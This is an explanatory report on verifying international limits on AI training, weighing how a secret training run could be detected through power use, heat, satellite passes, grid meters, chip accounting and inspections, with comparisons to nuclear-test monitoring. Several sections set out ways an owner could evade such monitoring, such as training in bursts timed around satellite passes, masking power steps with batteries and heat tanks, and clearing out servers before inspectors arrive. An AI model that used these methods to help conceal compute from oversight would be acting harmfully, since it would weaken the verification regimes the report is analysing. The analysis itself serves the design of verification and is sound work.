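Gradual losses would be harder to notice. If 5 per cent of 20 million chips stopped replying each year because they had failed, gone into storage or been retired, a million would be missing for innocent reasons, a hundred times as many as a 10,000-chip site needs. Inspectors could shorten the list of missing chips by asking owners to hand in or show their dead ones. They would then know which chips to look for, but would still have to find the building from its power use, its heat or an informant's tip.

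## Can stopping and starting hide a training run?

Stopping and starting is a poor way to hide a training run. It can make a site look inactive when a satellite passes, but it does not reduce the energy the run needs, and the owner has to hide more chips and cooling equipment to get the same output. An owner who can accept a slow run would attract less attention with a small site that runs continuously.

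Pausing a training run postpones the remaining arithmetic without reducing it, whereas a code book could shorten a U-boat's message by expressing the same information in fewer characters.

### The energy budget of a run

An H100 that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would need about 69 million hours for 10^26 operations. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the energy comes to

69 million hours × 1.3 kW ≈ 90 million kWh = 90 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

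The 1.3 kilowatts come from the equipment's rating. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 to include the rest of the server and the network. But Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) found in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* that even demanding training used on average no more than 76 per cent of the rating, or about 0.97 kilowatts per chip. Cooling and losses in the building's power equipment typically add 20 to 40 per cent, which brings the total back to between 1.2 and 1.4 kilowatts.

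Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 310 GWh and 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is 1.26 kilowatts per chip, but the estimate uses similar multipliers, so it is not an independent check.

The budget is fixed only for particular hardware run in a particular way. Baker and colleagues note that raising a chip's clock speed increases its power use faster than its output. So, within limits, chips use less energy per operation when they run slowly and steadily than when they run in fast bursts.

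A whole project also needs more energy than its final run. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that final training runs made up less than a quarter of research computing at three AI companies, with experiments and abandoned models taking most of the rest. A secret project that had to do all its own experiments might therefore need 360 GWh or more. But it could spread the experiments over small machines or avoid many of them by copying published methods.

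### One hour in ten

The duty cycle is the share of the time that the chips are running. It determines how long a run takes:

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × duty cycle).

All four schedules below complete 10^26 operations and use about 90 GWh.

| Schedule | H100s | Peak power | Average power | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 100,000 | 130 MW | 130 MW | 29 days |
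| One hour in ten | 100,000 | 130 MW | 13 MW | 290 days |
| Continuous | 10,000 | 13 MW | 13 MW | 290 days |
| One hour in ten | 1,000,000 | 1,300 MW | 130 MW | 29 days |

If 100,000 chips run for one hour in ten, they take as long to finish a training run as 10,000 chips running continuously. The owner has to buy and hide ten times as many chips, and because the cooling has to handle the peak, the site needs about 125 large chillers instead of a dozen. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult to conceal, whereas one of 10,000 is near the size below which detection becomes much harder, so by their measure the smaller, continuous run is easier to hide.

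The extra chips are also expensive. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 uses a rental price of about $2 per H100-hour. At that price, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, and keeping 90,000 extra chips for 290 days costs another $1.25 billion.

Idle chips use power too. If idle servers drew a fifth of their full power, 100,000 chips would draw 26 megawatts between bursts, twice what the small site draws while training. Over 290 days, the servers would use more energy idling than training. To avoid this, the owner would have to switch them off completely after each burst, which would make every restart slower.

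To train in bursts and still finish in 29 days, an owner would need a million chips and 1.3 gigawatts of peak power. The largest AI site by power on Epoch AI's list, in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1.037 gigawatts of computing equipment.

Training in bursts makes more sense if the chips are already there for another purpose. A company with 100,000 declared chips could run forbidden training on them for one hour in every ten and serve customers the rest of the time. It would need no extra buildings and might cause no large swings in power use. But the company would be hiding a workload at a known site, where inspectors can put sensors next to the chips.

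### Occasional looks from orbit

A thermal satellite can check a site only when it passes over and the sky is clear. Suppose the looks come at random times and each one shows reliably whether the cooling equipment is warm. If the site runs for a share *d* of the time, the chance that at least one of *n* looks catches it running is

1 − (1 − d)^n.

At a duty cycle of 10 per cent, a single look has a 10 per cent chance of catching the run while it is active. The chance of catching it at least once rises to 90 per cent with 22 looks and 99 per cent with 44. With one pass a day and cloud on half the days, a satellite would need about three months to get 44 looks, less than a third of the 290-day run.

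| Duty cycle | Looks needed for a 99% chance | Time for 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 58 days |
| 10% | 44 | 290 days |
| 1% | 459 | 8 years |

Lowering the duty cycle increases the number of looks needed, but it also gives the satellite more time to take them. The 100,000 chips have to run for 29 days in total however the owner divides up the time. A satellite that took one clear picture a day at random times would therefore catch them running about 29 times on average.

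The small site's equipment would be warm in all 290 pictures, so a camera that could recognise both sites equally well would detect the small one first. Running in bursts therefore delays detection by this kind of sensor for some time, but it requires a site that is much easier to recognise.

A transformer also stays warm after a burst ends. One with a time constant of two and a half hours would reach about a third of its full temperature rise during an hour-long burst, and would still be at a tenth of the full rise three hours later. If a camera could detect that tenth, the site would look active about 40 per cent of the time, and ten observations would give a 99 per cent chance of detecting the activity at least once.

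All these figures assume that the owner cannot predict when the looks will happen. But amateur observers publish the orbits of many satellites, and many imaging satellites cross a given place at about the same local time each day. If the chips run only at night and the satellite always passes in the morning, 44 looks may reveal no more than one. Before India's nuclear tests of May 1998, its engineers did much of the preparation when they expected no American satellite overhead, and US intelligence gave no warning.

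An owner could avoid one predictable satellite and still run most of the time. Stopping for an hour around a daily pass would lose only 4 per cent of the output and would give the chillers time to cool, though not the transformers. With a pass every two hours, the same pauses would lose half the output. Searchers can therefore increase the lost output by adding satellites in different orbits, and make the tactic unreliable by using aircraft or changing orbits without notice.

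An optical camera shows the chillers even when they are idle, so for that sensor the duty cycle is always 100 per cent.

### Steps on the grid and totals on the meter

A site that runs steadily causes one large change in the grid's load when it starts and another when it stops. A site that runs for one hour in ten over 290 days causes nearly 1,400 such changes. If the owner switched 100,000 chips on or off at once, each change would be 130 megawatts, below the minimum of 330 megawatts that published arrival-time methods need on the eastern US grid.

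Repetition could make up for some of that. Averaging *n* similar steps reduces random noise by a factor of √n, so 1,400 steps could stand out about 37 times more clearly than one. This calculated gain has not been tested, and it depends on the searcher working out when the steps occurred, which would be feasible with a regular schedule but much harder with an irregular one. The owner could also start the chips in groups over several minutes, which would make each step less abrupt but waste some computing time.

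The site with a million chips would be far easier to detect, because it would cause about 140 steps in a month, each about as large as the sudden loss of a big power station.

Doing a training run in bursts makes almost no difference to its monthly electricity use. The small continuous site and the 100,000-chip site that runs one hour in ten would each use about 9.5 GWh a month, so a utility could find either by comparing total use with the customer's declared business.

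Large customers also usually have meters that record their use every 15 to 60 minutes, and many pay a charge based on their highest demand. Those records would show if a customer's average use was only 10 per cent of its peak, far below the 60 to 80 per cent of capacity that AI data centres typically average. Like the Boresight recorders, these meters run all the time, so they record short bursts too. In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues found that a faster meter beside the building could detect the rhythm of training within a five-minute window, and an hour-long burst contains 12 such windows.

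### Hiding the bursts with storage

A large battery could remove the steps. In each ten-hour cycle, the 100,000 chips use 130 megawatt-hours during their one active hour. If the site draws a steady 13 megawatts from the grid, the grid supplies 13 of those and the battery has to supply the other

130 − 13 = 117 megawatt-hours.

It then recharges at 13 megawatts over the next nine hours. Charging and discharging losses would raise the steady draw to about 15 megawatts.

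A battery of that size is large but not unusual. At 4 megawatt-hours per unit, it would fill about 30 shipping containers, or more if the units took longer than an hour to discharge. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that data centres could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030, and this one would equal about half a per cent of that.

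Developers also have an innocent reason to install them. A new site may wait years for a large grid connection, and *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes how solar panels and batteries can let the site run with a smaller one.

Longer bursts require a larger battery. If the chips ran for one day in ten instead of one hour in ten, the battery would have to hold about 2,800 megawatt-hours, or 700 containers. Most grid batteries discharge within a few hours, so this method suits short bursts.

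Water could store the heat in the same way. To release heat at a steady 13 megawatts, the site would have to store 117 megawatt-hours during each burst. If the water warmed by 10 degrees, this would take a tank of about 10,000 cubic metres, the volume of four Olympic swimming pools. The owner could then install only a tenth of the chillers.

With both a battery and a tank, the site would look from a distance much like the 13-megawatt site that runs continuously. Its owner would have bought this storage and 90,000 extra chips to achieve the same result as the smaller site.

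### What each restart costs

A training run can survive interruptions because the software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model and the other data needed to continue. The chips can stop after a checkpoint and resume from it hours later.

The closest real test of stop-start training comes from research on renewable energy. Wind and solar farms sometimes produce more than the grid can take, and operators then discard the surplus. In *Distributed LLM Pretraining During Renewable Curtailment Windows*, Wiesner, Becker and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 561 million parameters only when such a surplus was likely. They used three clusters of four Nvidia A100 chips each and replayed records from California, Texas and South Australia to decide when each cluster could run. When two regions had a surplus at once, both clusters trained and averaged their models every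 ten minutes.

Despite the interruptions, the model's best score for predicting text was about the same as that of a model trained continuously on one cluster. Training used 37.7 kilowatt-hours instead of 36.0, about 5 per cent more, but finished in 14.6 hours instead of 17.8 because two clusters sometimes ran at once.

Short sessions were less efficient. Each ten-minute round lost about 115 seconds to exchanging models and restarting the software, so the chips computed for roughly 80 per cent of the time. Starting a cluster from nothing took about five minutes, or 8 per cent of an hour-long burst.

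The trial was tiny, and the surplus periods overlapped so well that training hardly ever stopped completely. It therefore provides little evidence about a site that is idle nine hours out of ten. A longer pause should not damage a saved model, but restarting 100,000 chips may take much longer than restarting four. If starting and stopping took 15 minutes in total, the owner would lose a quarter of each hour-long burst, and the 290-day run would take about 385 days. Longer bursts would lose less time to restarts but need bigger batteries.

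An owner could also have several sites take turns running the training, so that each is quiet most of the time. Each switch would require moving the checkpoint. For a model with 10^12 parameters, the checkpoint would be about 16 terabytes and would take three and a half hours to transfer at 10 gigabits per second. *Green Distributed AI Training* (2025) studies this problem for small data centres next to wind and solar farms, and concentrates on jobs that fit in the memory of a single chip.

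If sites take turns running, the developer also needs more of them. Ten 10,000-chip sites that each run a tenth of the time do only as much work as one such site running continuously, or as ten 1,000-chip sites running continuously.

### Data centres with innocent reasons to vary

A site that trains in bursts would stand out less if many legitimate data centres also raised and lowered their power, and some are starting to. Grid operators want large customers that can cut back when electricity is scarce, and developers hope that offering this flexibility will get them connected sooner. In September 2026 Emerald AI, Google, Nvidia and others launched the AI Energy Management Alliance to promote it.

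Field trials show that AI clusters can vary their power quickly. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) reports 33 experiments, each lasting three to six hours, on a cluster of 256 chips in Phoenix, Arizona. During that trial, the cluster cut its power by 25 per cent for three hours. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, tested a 130-kilowatt cluster in London for five days. The cluster cut its power by about 30 per cent within 40 seconds, held reductions of 10 to 40 per cent for two to ten hours, and met all of its more than 200 power targets. Most of the team work for Emerald AI, which makes the control software, but the cluster's owner supplied meter readings from the racks.

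These reductions are much shallower than the drop at a site that shuts down completely. The operators slowed or delayed less urgent jobs and kept the important ones running. *Shift or curtail?* (2026) estimates that a large data centre could cut its power by roughly a quarter for several hours.

Deeper cuts may become normal, but only for a few hours a year. *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, 2026) models the addition of 50 gigawatts of large loads in the United States without new power plants. In the best locations, those loads would have to cut back for an average of 16 hours a year. In 14 of the 16 regions, they would have to cut their grid power by more than 90 per cent for at least one hour. By comparison, a site with a 10 per cent duty cycle would be off for about 7,900 hours a year.

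Flexible data centres would therefore make an occasional large step look normal, but not a site that is usually off. A grid operator could also compare each drop with the instructions it had sent. A foreign searcher would seldom have those instructions, so it would find the steps harder to interpret.

Renewable power offers a better excuse, because a site that runs only when the sun shines or when a wind farm has a surplus would have an obvious economic reason to stop and start. It would also need less energy storage than a site that used the same farm around the clock. According to US government figures that Wiesner and colleagues cite, California discarded 3.4 million megawatt-hours of wind and solar power in 2024, enough for more than 35 training runs of 10^26 operations. But the chips would still have to be next to a wind or solar farm, which is easy to find.

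### Training that needs less energy

The nearest equivalent to a German code book is a better training method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about sixfold each year. Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has also risen by 40 per cent a year.

If both trends continued, the energy needed to reach a given ability would fall by a factor of about eight each year:

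6 × 1.4 = 8.4.

A run that needs 90 GWh today would need about 11 GWh a year from now. Over 290 days, it would draw an average of 1.5 megawatts instead of 13, and a site that small would look much like an ordinary commercial building. The sixfold estimate is uncertain, and a secret project would have to obtain the new chips and learn the new methods. Still, even half that rate of progress would hide a run better than any burst schedule, because it reduces all the chips, cooling and electricity the run needs.

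Waiting can therefore be more useful to the owner than pausing. Suppose someone with 10,000 H100s waits 145 days before starting. At a sixfold annual improvement, the run would then need about half as many operations and take 142 days, finishing at about the same time as if it had started immediately. It would use about half the energy, and searchers would have about half as long to detect it.

Developers who want to lead the field have less freedom to wait or to run slowly. Epoch AI says many training runs already last more than 100 days, and it expects durations to grow more slowly because developers benefit from short cycles when progress is rapid. In August 2025 it forecast that the power needed for the largest runs would grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 each year and reach 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. Kaplan's later figures for Anthropic suggest that some leading models need less computing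 than outsiders assumed, so power needs may grow more slowly than that. But a secret project trying to match the largest runs would probably still need a bigger site each year, while one that only copied older models could use a smaller site.

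## What would a sensor network have to achieve before anyone could rely on it?

A sensor network would have to raise few enough false alarms that someone could check every alarm before the training run finished. Nobody has shown that any combination of heat, power and traffic sensors can do this for a 10,000-chip site in a country that refuses to cooperate.

Checking an alarm at sea took little effort. An escort followed an HF/DF bearing for a few miles, without needing anyone's permission, and returned to the convoy if it found nothing. An alarm about a building would lead first to closer satellite images, then perhaps to an informant or an intercepted message, and finally to an on-site inspection. Each step takes more effort than the last, and the inspection needs the host government's consent. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze detection but leave open what should follow it.

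### How many alarms would be false?

Pilz and Heim's estimate allows for up to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts. Suppose one of them is secretly training a model, and a sensor flags 90 per cent of secret training sites and 1 per cent of innocent ones. It would flag about 300 innocent sites, so the chance that any given alarm is real is

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 300) ≈ 0.3 per cent.

A government searching its own territory could visit 300 buildings. The International Atomic Energy Agency makes roughly 3,000 field visits a year, mostly to declared sites. But rival states allow each other far fewer. New START, the US-Russian nuclear arms treaty that expired in 2026, gave each side 18 inspections a year, and at that rate 300 visits would take almost 17 years. Keeping the number of visits to 18 would require a false-alarm rate of 0.06 per cent.

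Large sites are easier to search for partly because there are fewer candidates. Pilz and Heim estimate that there are at most 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, so the same sensor would wrongly flag only about 13 of them. But a converted factory would not be on either list, and adding ordinary industrial buildings to the search would produce many more false alarms.

### What a second sensor adds

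If investigators act only when two sensors agree, and the sensors' errors are independent, the second sensor removes 99 per cent of the first one's false alarms.

| Sensors that must agree | Innocent sites flagged | Chance of flagging the real site | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 300 | 90% | 0.3% |
| Two, with independent errors | 3 | 81% | 21% |
| Three, with independent errors | 0.03 | 73% | 96% |
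| Two, if the second repeats 30% of the first one's false alarms | 90 | 81% | 0.9% |

The last row is probably closest to what searchers would face. A cold store has chillers on its roof, stays warm at night and draws steady power around the clock, so an optical camera, a thermal camera and an electricity meter could all mistake it for a data centre for the same reason. Repeated observations with one sensor have the same weakness. They average out clouds and random noise, but they don't make a cryptocurrency mine look any less like an AI site.

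Two sensors that each miss 10 per cent of sites may also miss the same ones, because a government that disguises the chillers will probably falsify the utility's records as well.

The most useful second sensor is therefore one whose errors have different causes. A fast meter that detects the rhythm of training would rule out a cold store, though someone would first have to attach it to the right cable. Chip sales records would also help, because the operator of a cold store has no reason to buy the chips.

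### How seismologists dealt with the same problem

An underground nuclear test shakes the ground much like a small earthquake. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how this similarity divided the United States and the Soviet Union in early 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had proposed three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than figures worked out by technical experts. Inspections also created opportunities for spying. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, which would have needed inspections most.

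Seismologists later became much better at telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, whereas most earthquakes happen when two blocks of rock slide past each other. An explosion therefore makes weaker surface waves than an earthquake that sends equally strong waves through the Earth's interior. Depth also helps, because a seismic event 20 kilometres down is too deep to be a test in a drilled shaft.

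The International Monitoring System, the network for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, is designed to have 321 stations. Of these, 170 detect ground waves, 11 detect sound in the oceans, 60 detect very low-pitched sound in the air, and 80 sample the air for radioactive particles. Half of the air-sampling stations also measure radioactive xenon, a gas that can leak from an underground test. Different kinds of station are prone to different false alarms. Ground-wave stations can pick up quarry blasts, which release no xenon, and xenon detectors can pick up gas from medical isotope factories, which don't shake the ground.

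The designers wanted the network to detect a 1-kiloton explosion anywhere in the world, and in many regions it can detect smaller ones. North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, yielded less than 1 kiloton. More than 20 seismic stations recorded it, although the network was unfinished. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected xenon consistent with the test.

The network has also helped to identify false alarms. In August 1997 US officials suspected a nuclear test at Russia's Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists placed the event under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site, and the CIA later accepted that it was not a nuclear explosion.

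Inspectors can use an alarm from this network to decide where to go. The treaty limits an inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, a circle about 18 kilometres in radius. The wall-socket method locates a grid disturbance with a median error of 135 kilometres, and a circle with that radius is 57 times as large as the treaty allows. Even 1,000 square kilometres of an industrial region could contain thousands of buildings to check, whereas a remote test site has few.

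Inspectors would arrive within six days of a request, if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council approved. Six days might be long enough to empty a data centre. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 servers of about 130 kilograms each. Eight or nine lorries could carry the total load of roughly 160 tonnes. The chillers and power lines would stay behind, but the owner could say they had served something else. An underground test leaves a cavity and radioactive debris, which are much harder to explain.

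No one has yet used this inspection procedure, because the treaty is not in force. Nine of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, have not done so or have withdrawn their ratification. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could verify it. Good sensors made a ban easier to defend but have not been enough to bring the treaty into force.

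### One explosion or nine months of computing

A 1-kiloton explosion releases about 1.2 gigawatt-hours in a fraction of a second. A training run of 10^26 operations uses about 90 gigawatt-hours, as much as 77 such explosions, but on 10,000 H100s it uses that energy over nine and a half months and draws no more power at any moment than a large factory.

A tester can weaken a nuclear bomb's seismic signal, perhaps by a factor of 70 in ideal conditions, by setting it off in a large underground cavity. But digging the cavity is a big project that satellites might notice. A country developing an advanced weapon also usually wants several tests, and each one gives the network another chance to detect a signal.

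A secret AI developer may need only one successful training run. Searchers have months to find the run while it is under way, far longer than a seismic station has to record a nuclear test. Once it ends, the developer can copy the model onto a few hard drives and shut the site down. Finding the building a year later would prove a violation, but the developer could still have the model.

### Counting chips from the factory

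Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings partly because they think a state that already had the chips could probably hide a cluster of 5,000. The chips are not physically distinctive, and the extra cooling is fairly easy to conceal. Even if splitting a training run across 20 such clusters raised its cost by 30 per cent, a state could afford it.

They also argue that a search of all large data centres would mostly turn up buildings without AI chips, because more than 80 per cent of the electricity that data centres used in 2024 went to work other than AI. Some buildings would hold a government's classified networks, and that government would not want foreigners inside. Chip production is much more concentrated, so inspectors would need to watch fewer than 20 factories.

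Koopmanschap and Barten add that one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory used with those chips. They consider a secret factory for leading AI chips infeasible for now.

Accounting for the chips that already exist when an agreement begins is harder. Of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's count, 4.5 million have no named owner. Epoch AI places 1.12 million of those in China and the other 3.36 million elsewhere. The count is an estimate, because manufacturers rarely publish exact sales and Epoch AI has to infer them from figures such as revenue and average prices. A 5 per cent error in the total would be about a million H100-equivalents. A government that could demand the manufacturers' sales records could make a more accurate count.

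### How many chips could go missing?

The most detailed public estimates come from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which a group of forecasters published in July 2026. It sets out Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who helped with the writing, reports that the group expects investigators to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most are in giant data centres that would be hard to hide, and investigators would use customer records to trace the others.

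The group also estimated, with 80 per cent confidence, that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity without the United States obtaining unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China began diverting a year before the agreement and that both governments acted competently.

Astral Codex Ten applies the 98.5 per cent figure first to all the world's chips and later to China's alone. If China owned a tenth of the world's chips, a hidden 1.5 per cent of the world total would be 15 per cent of China's chips, not 1.5 per cent.

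Even the low estimate, 0.1 per cent of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents counted in 2026, leaves enough chips for a forbidden training run. That is about 20,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10^26 operations in just under five months. At 1.4 per cent, there would be about 283,000, which could do the same in ten days. The world will have many more chips by 2029, and the group's median estimate for the secret project is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the chips.

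The AI Futures Project considers that tolerable because it applies a different test, which is whether a project could gain a decisive advantage. It calculates that a project with 1.5 per cent of the world's computing would need more than a decade to do so, according to Astral Codex Ten. US arms negotiators in the 1980s similarly called a treaty verifiable if they could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. An agreement that bans every training run above 10^26 operations would need much tighter accounting than one meant to prevent a decisive lead.

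A large hidden stock would also make the sensors more useful. At 10,000 chips per site, 1.5 million chips would need 150 sites. If those were among 30,000 candidates, the 90 per cent sensor would flag 135 of them and wrongly flag about 300 others, so nearly a third of its alarms would be real. Finding one site might be enough to expose the violation.

### What critics say about chip accounting

Smuggling is the best evidence that chips are hard to track. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At 1.3 kilowatts each, that would be over a million H100s, or nearly 6 per cent of the 2026 world total. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI computing. Not all of that half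 is hidden, because the remotely accessed chips are in data centres abroad.

These figures do not refute the 1.4 per cent estimate, because the smuggling took place over several years without the controls that Plan A assumes. The trade also left records. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company filings to identify three likely routes into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. But a chip's route into a country does not reveal which building it is in.

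Some critics think the AI Futures Project worries too much about secret projects. In the discussion below its announcement, one argued that two governments frightened enough of AI to sign such an agreement would not want to cheat. This critic also put the chance that spies would uncover a secret project at over 70 per cent, and said that most of the chips might fail after about five years without replacements. Another commenter replied that each government would still gain power from AI slightly better than the agreement allowed, however dangerous both thought AI was. Neither offered data. The group itself is unsure, and *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) lists secret projects among the subjects on which the group's members had different intuitions.

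Scher and Thiergart acknowledge another gap in a register, which covers only what the rules define as an AI chip. If developers learned to train large models on many pooled gaming chips, inspectors would have to track consumer hardware, which would greatly reduce privacy. They still recommend monitoring data centre construction as well as chips.

Chip records and sensors work best together. If records showed that 10,000 chips had disappeared in a province with 300 possible sites, a sensor with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would wrongly flag only about three of them. The records would serve as an independent second sensor, unless the same government had falsified both the records and the sensor data.

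### Who would run the network, and what a host could refuse

An intelligence agency could run the satellites alone, but other governments would have to trust its findings, and the agency might not want to reveal how good its sensors are. The nuclear-test network avoids this problem by sending its data to all member states. Its staff in Vienna analyse the data but leave each government to decide whether an event was a nuclear test.

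Daley sketches a similar body for AI. A secretariat run jointly by the United States and China would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and other monitoring. If something looked wrong, it would ask for "managed access", a visit under rules that protect unrelated secrets. The two sides would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on its consequences. Daley warns that better analysis of such data would catch more violations but also reveal more about each side's legitimate work, so both would have a reason to restrict it.

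A host state cannot stop a satellite from passing overhead, but it can refuse overflights, utility records, sensors on its soil, visits and almost everything else. It can also withdraw cooperation at a critical time. In August 2019, shortly after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test range, several of the nuclear-test network's radionuclide stations in Russia stopped sending data, and outsiders noticed the gap but lost the measurements.

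A right to inspect is of little use if governments won't invoke it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

### Legal limits on searching at home

A government must also obey its own law when it looks for sites on its own territory. The leading American case on thermal sensing, *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), began when federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing cannabis under lamps at home in Oregon. They scanned the house from a car with a thermal imager and found part of it unusually warm. They used that reading, along with informants' tips and electricity bills, to obtain a warrant, and found more than 100 plants.

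The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the scan was itself a search and needed a warrant. The rule applies when police use a device that is not in general public use to learn details of a home that they could otherwise learn only by going in. Searchers for a hidden data centre would combine much the same evidence as the agents did.

Businesses have less protection than homes. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Court let environmental officials photograph a chemical plant from an aircraft without a warrant, though it suggested that using more advanced equipment, such as satellite technology, might require one. A thermal survey of a whole district would also record people's homes, so it would be closer to *Kyllo*. As companies sell more thermal satellite images, the government could argue that the technology is in general public use.

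Courts have also limited the use of electricity data. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a city utility in Naperville, Illinois, carried out a search by recording household use every 15 minutes, but allowed the practice because the city was managing its grid and not investigating crimes. In Sacramento, California, a utility screened its customers for high consumption and gave police more than 33,000 tips about possible cannabis growers. A state judge ruled in 2025 that this broke California's privacy law because police were looking through everyone's records without suspecting anyone.

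Legislators could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring utilities to report every customer that draws more than 10 megawatts, since there are few of them. A 100-kilowatt threshold would cover a vast number of ordinary businesses and produce far more false alarms.
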